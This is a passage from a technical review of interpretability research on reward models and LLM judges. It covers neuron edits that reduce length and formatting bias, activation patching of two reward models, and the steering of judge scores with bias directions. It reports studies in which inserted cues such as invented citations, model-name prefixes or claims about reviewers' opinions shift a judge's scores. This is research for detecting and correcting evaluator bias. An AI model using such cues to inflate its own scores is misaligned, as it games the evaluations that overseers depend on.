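| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.78 / 39.49 / 43.11 | 49.74 / 51.19 / 47.07 | 7.64 / 7.62 / 7.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 58.77 / 59.19 / 59.92 | 57.24 / 56.62 / 55.55 | 8.01 / 7.89 / 7.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.32 / 57.76 / 60.60 | 58.56 / 60.52 / 51.32 | 8.07 / 8.15 / 7.96 |

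CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations, by 2.2 points on average. It raised the plain win rate in three and hardly changed the average MT-Bench score. The length-trend correction raised the length-controlled rate more, by 3.5 points, but lowered the plain rate by 2.9. The length penalty, not shown in the table, gave the highest length-controlled rate in every combination but lowered the plain rate by 5.3 points on average. CIRM is the best of the three for users who like long answers.

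Shinoda and colleagues also compare the small edited models with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a far larger reward model. The Llama policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.63% with labels from the 70B model and 41.89% with labels from the edited GRM. But the small models were close to the large one even before editing. The Gemma policy reached 58.77% with the unedited GRM and 58.98% with the 70B model.

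### What could explain the gains

If CIRM works by removing style preferences, the edited reward models should choose fewer long or heavily formatted responses as training examples. The team measured how often the preferred response in a training pair had more of each feature than the rejected one.

| Feature | GRM, before → after | FsfairX, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 54.85% → 51.71% | 63.19% → 63.35% |
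| Paragraphs | 55.88% → 52.14% | 57.44% → 57.75% |
| Overlap | 55.51% → 55.99% | 54.56% → 54.24% |
| Exclamation marks | 67.61% → 61.90% | 51.95% → 53.02% |
| Bold text | 65.25% → 64.97% | 67.13% → 68.27% |

In GRM, the shares fell for every feature except overlap. The largest drop was for exclamation marks, which is fair evidence that the edit weakened some of the preferences it targeted. In FsfairX, four of the five shares rose slightly. The policies trained with FsfairX still improved by 1.7 and 2.4 points on the length-controlled measure, but a reduction in style bias can't explain these gains because none occurred.

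A weaker preference for length doesn't fully explain the gains with GRM either. The largest gain, 4.4 points, came with the Llama policy, whose answers didn't get shorter (2,193 characters on average before and 2,201 after). The Gemma policy's answers got slightly shorter, from 1,779 to 1,739 characters, but it gained only 0.4 points. If the weaker preference were producing the gains, we would expect the Gemma policy to gain more than the Llama policy.

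Chance could account for much of the improvement. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and separate training runs add variation. The published results include no error bars or repeated runs. Huang and colleagues reported that their correction gained about 9.5 points for Llama policies, while Shinoda and colleagues tested the same correction on the same chat model and measured gains of 2.2 and 5.3 points. The two teams used different training settings and had only one reward model in common, so these choices can change the results by more than the whole effect of CIRM.

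The team's ablation makes chance a more likely explanation for the full edit's 1.7-point gain. They trained the Llama policy with FsfairX five more times, each time leaving out the edits for one feature. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 37.06% to 40.02%, a wider spread than that gain. Leaving out the exclamation-mark edits, which changed 100 neurons, gave 37.06%, lower than the 37.78% with no edits. Yet the full edit had slightly increased the share of preferred responses with more exclamation marks. Random variation between runs explains that low score more easily than a large benefit from editing those 100 neurons.

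The edit might also have improved the training pairs in a way the five counts don't measure. DPO used only the best and worst of five responses, so a few changes among close scores could replace many training examples with little effect on benchmark accuracy. TruthfulQA scores rose in three of four combinations, but only by 0.3 points on average across all four. To separate these explanations, a researcher could repeat the training with several random seeds and add a control that fixes the same number of random neurons in the same layers and components. If that control produced similar gains, the neurons' correlation with style would not explain why the edit works.

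## Patching two reward models component by component

To find where a style preference or a judgement of correctness arises in a reward model, a researcher has to follow the score through the layers. Nadaf did this with the reward-lens library on two models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, the model that mixes 19 scores. Each has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with one attention and one MLP sublayer per layer. The test pairs came from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

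### From layer outputs to a score

Under the attribution formula, the score of a response is a sum of 65 terms, one for the embedding and one for each of the 64 sublayers. The score gap between two responses splits the same way. If both responses end in the same end-of-text marker, the embedding terms cancel, and the whole gap comes from the sublayers.

The split is not quite exact in practice, because Llama models rescale the final state before the head reads it. The rescaling divides by s, the root-mean-square size of the state's entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain g:

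r = (g∘w)·h_31 / s + b

Here g∘w is the elementwise product of g and w, and h_31 is the last token's hidden state after layer 31. Nadaf projects onto w alone, without g or s, so the 64 numbers need not add up to the model's actual score. An exact version would project onto g∘w and divide each response's terms by its own s.

The approximation is much rougher for ArmoRM. Nadaf takes w to be the plain average of the 19 heads, without the gating weights or the verbosity correction. The ArmoRM results therefore describe the components of that average, which is not the score the model outputs.

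### When the preference appears

Nadaf applies the same projection to the hidden state h_ℓ after each layer ℓ, computing w·h_ℓ for both responses and tracking the difference. The preference is taken to form at the first layer where this difference reaches half its final value, with that layer's depth expressed as a fraction of the network. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this depth, and the mean size of the final difference in each model's own units.

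| Category | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, correctness and verbosity both appear around layer 29. Their relative depths, 0.91 and 0.93, differ by less than one layer, so depth doesn't separate the two.

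The model may start judging answers before layer 29. The head learned w for the final state, and earlier layers may hold the same information in other directions, which later layers then write along w. Sun and colleagues and Shinoda and colleagues both found formatting signals in the early layers of other reward models. A depth of 0.90 is the point at which the head can read a preference, and style and correctness signals could travel separately until then.

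Nadaf attributes the earlier and more variable depths in ArmoRM to its many heads, but the size of the gaps could also explain them. Correctness has the smallest final gap (0.02), the earliest depth and the widest spread. When a gap is that small, half of it is easy to cross by chance in an early layer.

### The last MLPs get most of the credit

For each pair, Nadaf ranked the sublayers by the size of their contribution. The MLP of layer 31 was among the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category Nadaf lists, in both models. In Skywork, the MLPs of layers 28 to 30 were almost as consistent. ArmoRM's contributions were more spread out, and for safety the second most frequent component in the top ten was the MLP of layer 12, which appeared for 139 of 200 pairs.

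In Skywork, any two categories share at least nine of their top ten components, so the points for verbosity and correctness come from nearly the same sublayers. In ArmoRM, any two categories share six to eight.

This overlap is weak evidence that Skywork mixes style with correctness. A sublayer's output has 4,096 entries, so it can carry style in one direction and correctness in another, and the dot product with w combines both into a single number. RewardBench pairs also differ in many ways, so a pair in the correctness category can differ in style too.

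### Noising, denoising and zero ablation

Besides zero ablation, the library can patch in two directions. Noising copies a sublayer's output from the rejected response into the run on the preferred one, and denoising does the reverse.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same sublayer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus to any response with headings or bold text, and one sublayer detects headings while another detects bold text. If the preferred response has both, noising one detector changes nothing, because the other still triggers the bonus. Denoising either one adds the bonus to a plain response. If the bonus instead required both headings and bold text, noising either detector would remove it, and denoising just one would do nothing.

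Zero ablation needs no second response, but the sublayer may never produce zeros itself. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the sublayer's average output over a dataset a slightly better replacement. They generally recommend patching between two inputs, because this tests only what differs between them.

Nadaf's published results use noising. For one pair in each of three categories, Nadaf patched all 64 sublayers one at a time and computed the rank correlation between the size of each sublayer's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

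| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

In these pairs, a sublayer with a large attribution was no more likely than others to have a large patching effect. Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance. The p-values, as low as 0.0002, treat the 64 sublayers as the sample, so each applies only to the pair of texts it was computed from. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment used single pairs. Patching one pair took about 30 minutes, so 200 pairs would take about 100 hours on the same graphics processor.

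None of the three pairs comes from the verbosity category. The experiment can't show whether different sublayers are responsible for style and correctness.

### Why the two measures disagree

Some disagreement between attribution and the effect of disabling a sublayer is normal. Suppose an early sublayer A detects a mistake and writes a signal at right angles to w, and a later sublayer B reads that signal and takes 3 points off the score. Attribution gives A nothing and B 3 points, but disabling either one changes the score by 3. If a backup sublayer C makes up for 70% of B's effect when B is disabled, disabling B changes the score by only 0.9, although its attribution is still 3. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study that found about this much compensation.

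Nadaf similarly explains that late MLPs have almost no patching effect because parallel paths compensate for them, while nothing can make up for damage to the early layers. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest attributions were for the MLPs of layers 31 (5.60), 30 (1.90) and 29 (0.91). The largest patching effects were for the MLPs of layers 0 (30.31) and 1 (11.53) and the attention sublayer of layer 0 (6.09).

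But compensation can't explain a near-zero effect for the MLP of layer 31, because only the final rescaling and the head come after it. If its contributions to the two responses' scores differ by 5.60, copying its last-token output from one response to the other should change the score by about 5.60, apart from the rescaling, so attribution and patching should agree for this layer.

The lengths of the responses are a better explanation. The library copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text, so if the preferred response is longer, the library doesn't patch its last token. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP has no effect, however much that MLP contributes. Patching the MLP of layer 30 can affect the score only through the attention of layer 31, and patching the MLP of layer 29 only through the attention of the last two layers. Patching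 effects would therefore shrink towards the end of the network, where attributions are largest, and the copying rule alone could produce a negative correlation.

If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives an activation from partway through the other response, which is no better. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the three pairs, but the near-zero effects suggest that the preferred helpfulness response was longer. Repeating the test on responses of equal length would settle this.

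### An effect larger than the gap

The copying rule causes a different problem in the early layers. The two texts share a prompt, and a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so patching changes nothing until the responses begin. After that, tokens at the same position are usually unrelated words. The first MLP's output depends largely on the word at its position, so copying it at every position comes close to swapping one text for the other, although the original words' embeddings remain in the residual stream.

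A complete swap would change the score by the gap between the two responses, which averages 6.4 for helpfulness. Patching the first MLP changed it by 30.31, nearly five times that average. The gap for this pair may be larger than average, but Nadaf doesn't report it.

Patching a layer's hidden states at only some positions can have a larger effect than patching them at every position. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that patching every position is equivalent to replacing the input, provided the texts have the same length and their positions match. The effect of patching only some positions isn't capped at the effect of replacing the input. In the language model Pythia-410m, patching two words of a film review at layers 14 and 15 changed the answer about 1.2 times as much as replacing the whole review.

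An effect almost five times the average gap suggests something closer to damage. The patched run mixes parts of two different texts at every position, and a reward model would probably give such a mixture a very low score. If so, the effect of 30.31 shows that the model needs coherent input from its first layer, as it would for any pair of responses. The correctness pair has the same problem in the middle of the network, where the largest effects were 15.75, 13.94 and 13.03, for the attention sublayers of layers 11, 9 and 14, compared with an average gap of 4.5.

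### Hidden states that never occur naturally

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study what happens when an intervention creates a hidden state outside the model's normal range. Combining parts of two natural states can do this. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The team found such shifts in language models with three common intervention methods, including adding a difference of means.

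Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore the direction the state moved in. Others activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that recognizes class A when any of three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third, and natural B inputs activate none of them. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs changes the network's answer to A, but it activates only the third unit. This result could be mistaken for confirmation that the direction carries class A, even though the network never uses the third unit to identify real A inputs.

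An edit can also appear harmless in the contexts where researchers test it but change the output in others. For example, an edit to a middle layer of a reward model could pass a test on school mathematics and still distort scores for medical advice. The risk is much smaller at the last hidden state because only a linear head follows it. There are no silent units to activate, and changes orthogonal to w don't affect the score.

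The reward-lens library includes a check based on this work. It fits a normal distribution to each sublayer's natural activations and flags a patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean exceeds 2. This distance counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations between entries. The check labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original gap, and pernicious otherwise.

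Both thresholds are questionable. An ordinary activation with 4,096 entries lies about √4096 = 64 from the mean by this measure, so the library would flag almost every activation, patched or not, unless it rescales the distance. The label also depends on the size of the effect, so a patch that correctly finds an important sublayer would count as pernicious. Comparing each patched activation's distance with those of held-out natural activations would be more informative. Nadaf doesn't report results from the library's check for the patches above.

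### Pairs for a style test

A patching test of style against correctness needs responses that line up word for word. Four short answers would be enough for one question:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | The answer is definitely 12. | The answer is definitely 15. |
| Hedged | The answer is probably 12. | The answer is probably 15. |

If each adverb and each number is a single token, every position matches, so the last token always receives an activation from another last token. Patching between the rows measures how much each sublayer contributes to the effect of tone, and patching between the columns does the same for correctness. Repeating the tone patch in both columns would show whether the model treats a hedge differently when the answer is wrong, which the experiments by Fein and colleagues couldn't determine. With a few hundred questions, a researcher could compare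 the two sets of sublayers and put error bars on the difference.

Two controls would help rule out general damage. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how language models learn rules from examples, describes both. One copies activations from a prompt with the same rule but unrelated tokens, and the other patches an equal number of random attention heads outside the circuit under study. The team attributes an effect to the circuit only if the matched patch outperforms both controls. The equivalents here would be to copy activations from an answer that has the same tone and length but responds to a different question, and to patch random sublayers.

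A drop in score after noising is ambiguous because a broken hidden state will often lower the score. Denoising would be a useful addition because damage is less likely to raise a poor response's score to that of a good one. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise measuring a continuous quantity, such as the score gap, instead of accuracy.

Length pairs need a different approach because a long answer and a short one don't line up token by token. A researcher could copy the whole residual stream at the last token only, one layer at a time. Copying it after the final layer transfers the entire score gap, while copying it at an earlier layer transfers only the information already present at the last token. Plotting the results for length pairs and correctness pairs would show the layers at which each signal reaches the last token. Unlike the projection onto w, this method would also include signals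 that are not yet in a direction the head uses.

Positions also match when two different models read the same text. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses this setup to copy a layer's hidden states between a base language model and its preference-tuned version. The same method, applied to a reward model and the language model it came from, could show which layers preference training changed, but separating style from correctness would still require controlled pairs.

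### Six concept directions

Nadaf also computed difference-of-means directions for six concepts to study style more directly. For each direction v, the table gives its cosine with w and a "causal slope". To measure the slope, Nadaf added αv to the last token's hidden state, with α between −2 and 2, and recorded how many points the score changed per unit of α.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
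|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Skywork's scores rise in nearly straight lines as α grows. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the agreement concept as a linear direction. But the appendix gives the final layer as the default for both computing the direction and adding it back. For a linear head,

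w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v) = α‖w‖ cos(w, v)

Any direction, even a random one, gives a straight line here, with a slope equal to the cosine multiplied by the same constant. The ratios in the table fit this, ranging from 2.82 to 2.95. The small variation is probably due to rescaling and rounding. The slopes therefore give almost no information beyond the cosines. Adding the direction in an early or middle layer would be a real test, because the later layers could then respond to it.

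In ArmoRM the ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10. The cosine uses the plain average of the heads, while the measured score uses the gate, so the two no longer have to agree.

The cosines have a simple meaning too. Before scaling to length 1, the dot product of a difference of means with w is

w·(mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) = mean of r⁺ − mean of r⁻

So a positive cosine means that, apart from the rescaling step, the examples with the concept scored higher on average than those without it. In Skywork the cosine is positive for all six concepts, including hedging and confidence. If the hedging and confidence examples differed only in how sure they sounded, their directions would be roughly opposite, and one of the cosines would be negative. The examples with a concept probably share something else that raises their scores, such as being more fully written. The cosines between the six directions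 would show how large this shared component is.

Nadaf's tests on paired texts also conflict with the concept directions. The verbosity and confidence directions both point towards higher scores, but Skywork gave lower scores to the longer versions of three answers and the authoritative versions of two. Two or three pairs are too few to establish either preference. The agreement direction also points towards higher reward, but Skywork strongly penalized flattering agreement with false claims in two pairs. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalizes flattery. That may be right, but a component shared by all six contrasts would also produce the agreement direction's positive cosine.

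### Patching a single direction

Since one sublayer can write several signals, a researcher may want to patch only a direction instead of a whole output. To patch along v, a vector of length 1, from response A into response B, replace h_B with

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction v can change a model's output even when the model doesn't normally use v. Such a misleading direction is the sum of a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between the inputs but don't affect the output, and a dormant direction, along which activations hardly differ but can affect the output. Patching along the sum picks up the difference in the disconnected part and writes some of it into the dormant part.

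Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. If x = 1 and we patch from x′ = 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third entry would give the same output, but this patch leaves that entry unchanged.

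Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would switch the model's answer. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the disconnected part. Patching the entire MLP layer strengthened the preference by 8%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that the layer doesn't need to have learned anything about the task to produce such a result.

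By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the part of the direction that the main attention heads ignore was removed. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and confirming them with further tests.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They point out that the direction that is supposed to be genuine also fails the test. In the small network, the third entry has a disconnected part too, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure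 by arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

The objection about the small network is sound, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. The two teams mostly disagree about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about hidden structure in the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing any such effect with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which shows how much of it the network produces. By that standard, even the residual-stream direction has too large an effect, since patching the whole residual stream reduced the preference by only 123.6%.

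For a reward model, the distinction has practical consequences. Suppose verbose and concise answers get the same score, but their last hidden states differ by 4 along a direction d at right angles to w, and let w have length 1. Length has no effect on the score, so there is nothing to correct. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the score would still choose v = (d + w)/√2. Patching along v from a verbose answer into a concise one changes the score by

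(w·v)(v·4d) = (1/√2)(4/√2) = 2

If an engineer mistook this for a length bias and nulled v, the verbose answer would go from tied to 2 points behind, creating a length penalty where there was none.

A difference of means avoids this error. Here it points along d, where w has no weight, so patching or nulling it does not change the scores. More generally, patching along the difference of means at the last hidden state changes the score by exactly the average score gap between the two groups, when measured on the responses used to compute that difference. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive an approximate version for earlier layers, which holds if all pairs shift the hidden state along the same line. Before removing a trained direction, an engineer can compare its effect on the score with the actual score gap between matched responses.

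## Language models that judge in words instead of a single score

A developer can also ask an ordinary language model, called a judge, to score a policy's answers. The prompt contains the answer and an instruction such as "rate this from 1 to 10", and the judge writes a number, sometimes after its reasoning. Judges do well where answers need checking. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), most scalar reward models were about 70% accurate on mathematical reasoning, while judges reached over 90%. But a judge has no reward head w, so researchers have no single vector to compare with a style direction.

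### What to measure without a reward head

Just before a judge writes its score, its last hidden state h passes through the output matrix, which has one row u_s for each possible score s. Leaving out the final rescaling, the probability of each score and the expected score are

P(s) = e^(u_s·h) / Σ_t e^(u_t·h), E = Σ s P(s)

The number a judge writes is usually its most likely score, which leaves out the probabilities of the other scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. It writes 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the expected score consistently gave better judgements than the most likely one. The expected score is also more useful for experiments on hidden states because it responds to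 edits too small to change the written number.

If the judge chooses between answers A and B instead, the log-odds of choosing A are (u_A − u_B)·h, and u_A − u_B takes the place of w. The expected score is not linear in this way. A small change d in the hidden state changes it by about

Σ P(s)(s − E)(u_s·d)

For a judge undecided between two neighbouring scores, this is 25 times as large as for one that is 99% sure of one of them. The same style signal can therefore matter a great deal for one answer and hardly at all for another. Nulling a direction at this point is still the same as editing the output weights, once for each u_s. But if the judge has already written out its reasoning, any effect of style on that text remains.

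The requested output format also matters. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) located components that a model uses both for 1-to-5 ratings and for labels such as yes or no. They copied these components' activations from a prompt with a top rating into a prompt where the model would normally give the negative label. On RewardBench, this changed the label in every case for Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 5% to 41% of cases for four other models. They attribute the failures to the layers that turn a judgement into a label, though the copied activations may also carry less of the judgement in those models. A correction fitted to ratings may therefore not work when the same judge chooses between two answers.

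An engineer can avoid the written verdict. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of small models to predict a larger model's evaluations. The small models' own written evaluations matched the larger model's poorly. A judge with such a probe is effectively a scalar reward model, with the probe's weights as w.

### Seven cues and seven judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive study of how such cues affect a judge's hidden states. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA, and had six language models write the answers. They then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven cues, 63,000 versions in all. The table shows how much each cue changed the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave, which was 5.84 out of 10 for the original answers.

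| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that nobody has reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Sentiment | Neutral, scholarly words | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| Verbosity | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Condensed wording | −0.60 |
| Authority | An invented citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
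| Prestige | "GPT-4:" in front | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" in front | −0.38 |
| Diversity | Author from a positively perceived group | −0.19 | Author described as an extremist | −0.94 |
| Bandwagon | Note that most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Note that most disliked it | −1.56 |

All seven judges gave the unfavourable versions lower scores, with average penalties ranging from 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 (Qwen3-14B). Only verbosity and sentiment are clearly matters of style, since most of the other cues are claims about the answer's origin or reception. Emotional wording hardly affected the score, whereas the hedges that Fein and colleagues tested did affect the scores of scalar reward models. Condensing an answer lowered its score by 0.60 points, although graduate students who compared 250 pairs differing in verbosity rated the versions almost equal in quality (2.94 on a scale where 3 means equal).

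All these numbers are open to doubt because the published prompts have a slot for the answer but none for the question, although the team's formal description includes both. A judge that receives only "the answer is (B)" can't check whether B is right, so it has to rely mostly on the wording and any attached notes.

### A few directions for each cue

To find a cue's direction, Xu and colleagues ran the judge on both versions of an answer and, at each layer, subtracted one last-token hidden state from the other. They kept only pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least 2 points the expected way. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variance, depending on the cue, and the first five together accounted for 84% to 89%. The team therefore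 describes each cue's effect as a subspace of three to five dimensions.

This analysis first subtracts the average difference, so the percentages describe how the pairs vary around that average. The first direction was almost parallel to the average (cosine 0.94), so the pairs seem to vary most in how far they move along a common direction. Directions from classifiers trained to separate original answers from strongly displaced ones were less closely aligned with the average, with cosines of about 0.6.

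Selecting pairs by their change in score causes the same problem as HARVE's selection of fooled pairs, because the average difference then includes whatever lowers a score, even if it is unrelated to the cue. A direction computed from answers that lost points for being wrong might be similar. Xu and colleagues didn't compute that direction, though comparing the two would be the most direct test of whether the judge separates these cues from correctness.

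### Steering the scores

The team then added αv, a multiple of each direction v, to the hidden state at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for the α that changed the scores most while at least 93% of outputs remained valid scores and the ranking of answers stayed at least as close to the original as it did with the written cue. The table gives the distance between the score distributions before and after each change, in points. (If every score moves by the same amount, the distance is that amount.)

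| Unfavourable cue | Cue added to the text | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.61 | 1.46 | Not reported | 0.19 |

A cue's own direction had 6 to 11 times the effect of random directions, so the result isn't just general damage. Directions from other cues had about 40% to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction. Xu and colleagues conclude that the cues share part of a subspace and that each also has its own component. The shared part could simply be a direction for low scores.

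Steering also moved the scores about twice as far as the written cue did. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can change the score, but not that the cue normally acts through them. Steering at layer 31, which the team describes as the last, had the strongest effect in four of the five rows. Adding v there changes the score probabilities directly, much as in Nadaf's final-layer experiment on Skywork.

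### Corrections and right verdicts

To correct the bias, Xu and colleagues subtracted the direction when the judge scored answers whose scores a cue had lowered by at least 2 points. This closed 62% of the distance to the original score distribution for authority, 61% for bandwagon and 52% for refinement. With directions fitted on separate answers, it closed 54%, 51% and 45%. Having a language model rewrite the answer to remove the cue closed only 9% to 15% of it.

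The study reports only how closely the corrected scores preserved the ranking from the original scores, with rank correlations of 0.81, 0.67 and 0.83, so it doesn't show whether the correction harmed accuracy. A judge that ranked a wrong answer above a right one before the cue was added would get credit for doing so again. Most of the benchmarks have known answers, so the team could have measured accuracy directly.

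The test of the correction was also easy, because every corrected answer had started with a score that was too low, and any direction that raises scores would have helped. Subtracting the same vector for every answer would raise the scores of unaffected answers too. The team didn't report corrections for verbosity or sentiment, so the study provides no evidence on correcting a style bias.

The directions may be more useful for flagging unreliable scores. A linear classifier based on them predicted whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least 1 point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of its training. GPT-4o-mini, which read only the text, reached 0.62.

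Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, did check how correcting a bias affects right verdicts, but they studied a judge's bias towards its own writing. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other language models voted on which summary was better, and the team treated the majority vote as the right answer. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each attempted correction reversed. For the two steering vectors, the judge wasn't told who had written each summary.

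| Correction | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The difference-of-means vector mostly pushed the judge towards the other summary, regardless of which was better. Fein and colleagues found the same trade-off between correcting mistakes and preserving correct verdicts when they nulled the agreement direction in scalar reward models. Fine-tuning corrected fewer mistakes than the vector did but preserved far more of the correct verdicts, probably because its training examples included all three kinds.

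### Patching readability and factual errors

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, came closer to locating presentation and correctness in a judge. They studied Themis and Prometheus, two models trained to rate text from 1 to 5. They used GPT-4o to insert one error at a time into news summaries. Four kinds of error, such as misspellings and wrong tenses, made a summary harder to read but kept its facts, while four others, such as swapped names and numbers, made it false. They then patched activations from the run on the clean summary into the run on the faulty one and measured how much of the original rating returned.

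Information about both kinds of error took a similar route through the network. Attention carried it to the last token around the middle layers, and later MLPs turned it into a rating. When the team applied the output matrix to the hidden state after each layer, the rating appeared at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus for all eight kinds of error. The two kinds differed more in earlier layers. In Themis, readability errors also involved attention heads in layers 7 to 9, while factual errors involved few heads in those layers.

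This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of error share late components, though possibly in different directions, as in Skywork. Bad grammar is also a defect, while a longer or more formal answer may be just as good. Vasava and Jiang left out style changes because patching works best when an edit affects only a few known tokens. They also kept only pairs in which the error changed the rating, so the results don't show what happens when a judge misses an error.

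A researcher can measure a policy's preference between two responses as log P(chosen response) − log P(rejected response). *Alignment is Localized* measured this margin on 80 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Copying hidden states from the tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time, raised the margin most in the middle layers, while copying in the other direction changed little. The evidence for a single key layer is weak. A regression picked out layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences between the models at that layer went with smaller gains. The chosen and rejected responses also differ in both style and content, so layer swapping can't separate the two here. Length alone can affect the result, because a swap that makes every token slightly more likely raises the margin whenever the chosen response is longer.

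### Testing a judge for style

Most of the methods for scalar reward models, including matched pairs, difference-of-means directions and random controls, also work on judges. But none of these studies nulled a style direction in a judge and then checked its verdicts against known answers. To do this, researchers could give the judge the question with each of the four short answers proposed for patching (right or wrong, confident or hedged). They should compute the hedging direction from all the pairs, including those whose scores didn't change. Comparing expected scores before and after nulling would show whether the hedging penalty shrank and whether right answers still scored higher than wrong ones.

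If a judge reasons in writing, the researcher would need to run the test twice, once with the original reasoning held fixed and once with the judge writing new reasoning under the edit. If nulling works only in the second run, most of the bias enters through the reasoning, so an edit just before the score would come too late to remove most of it.
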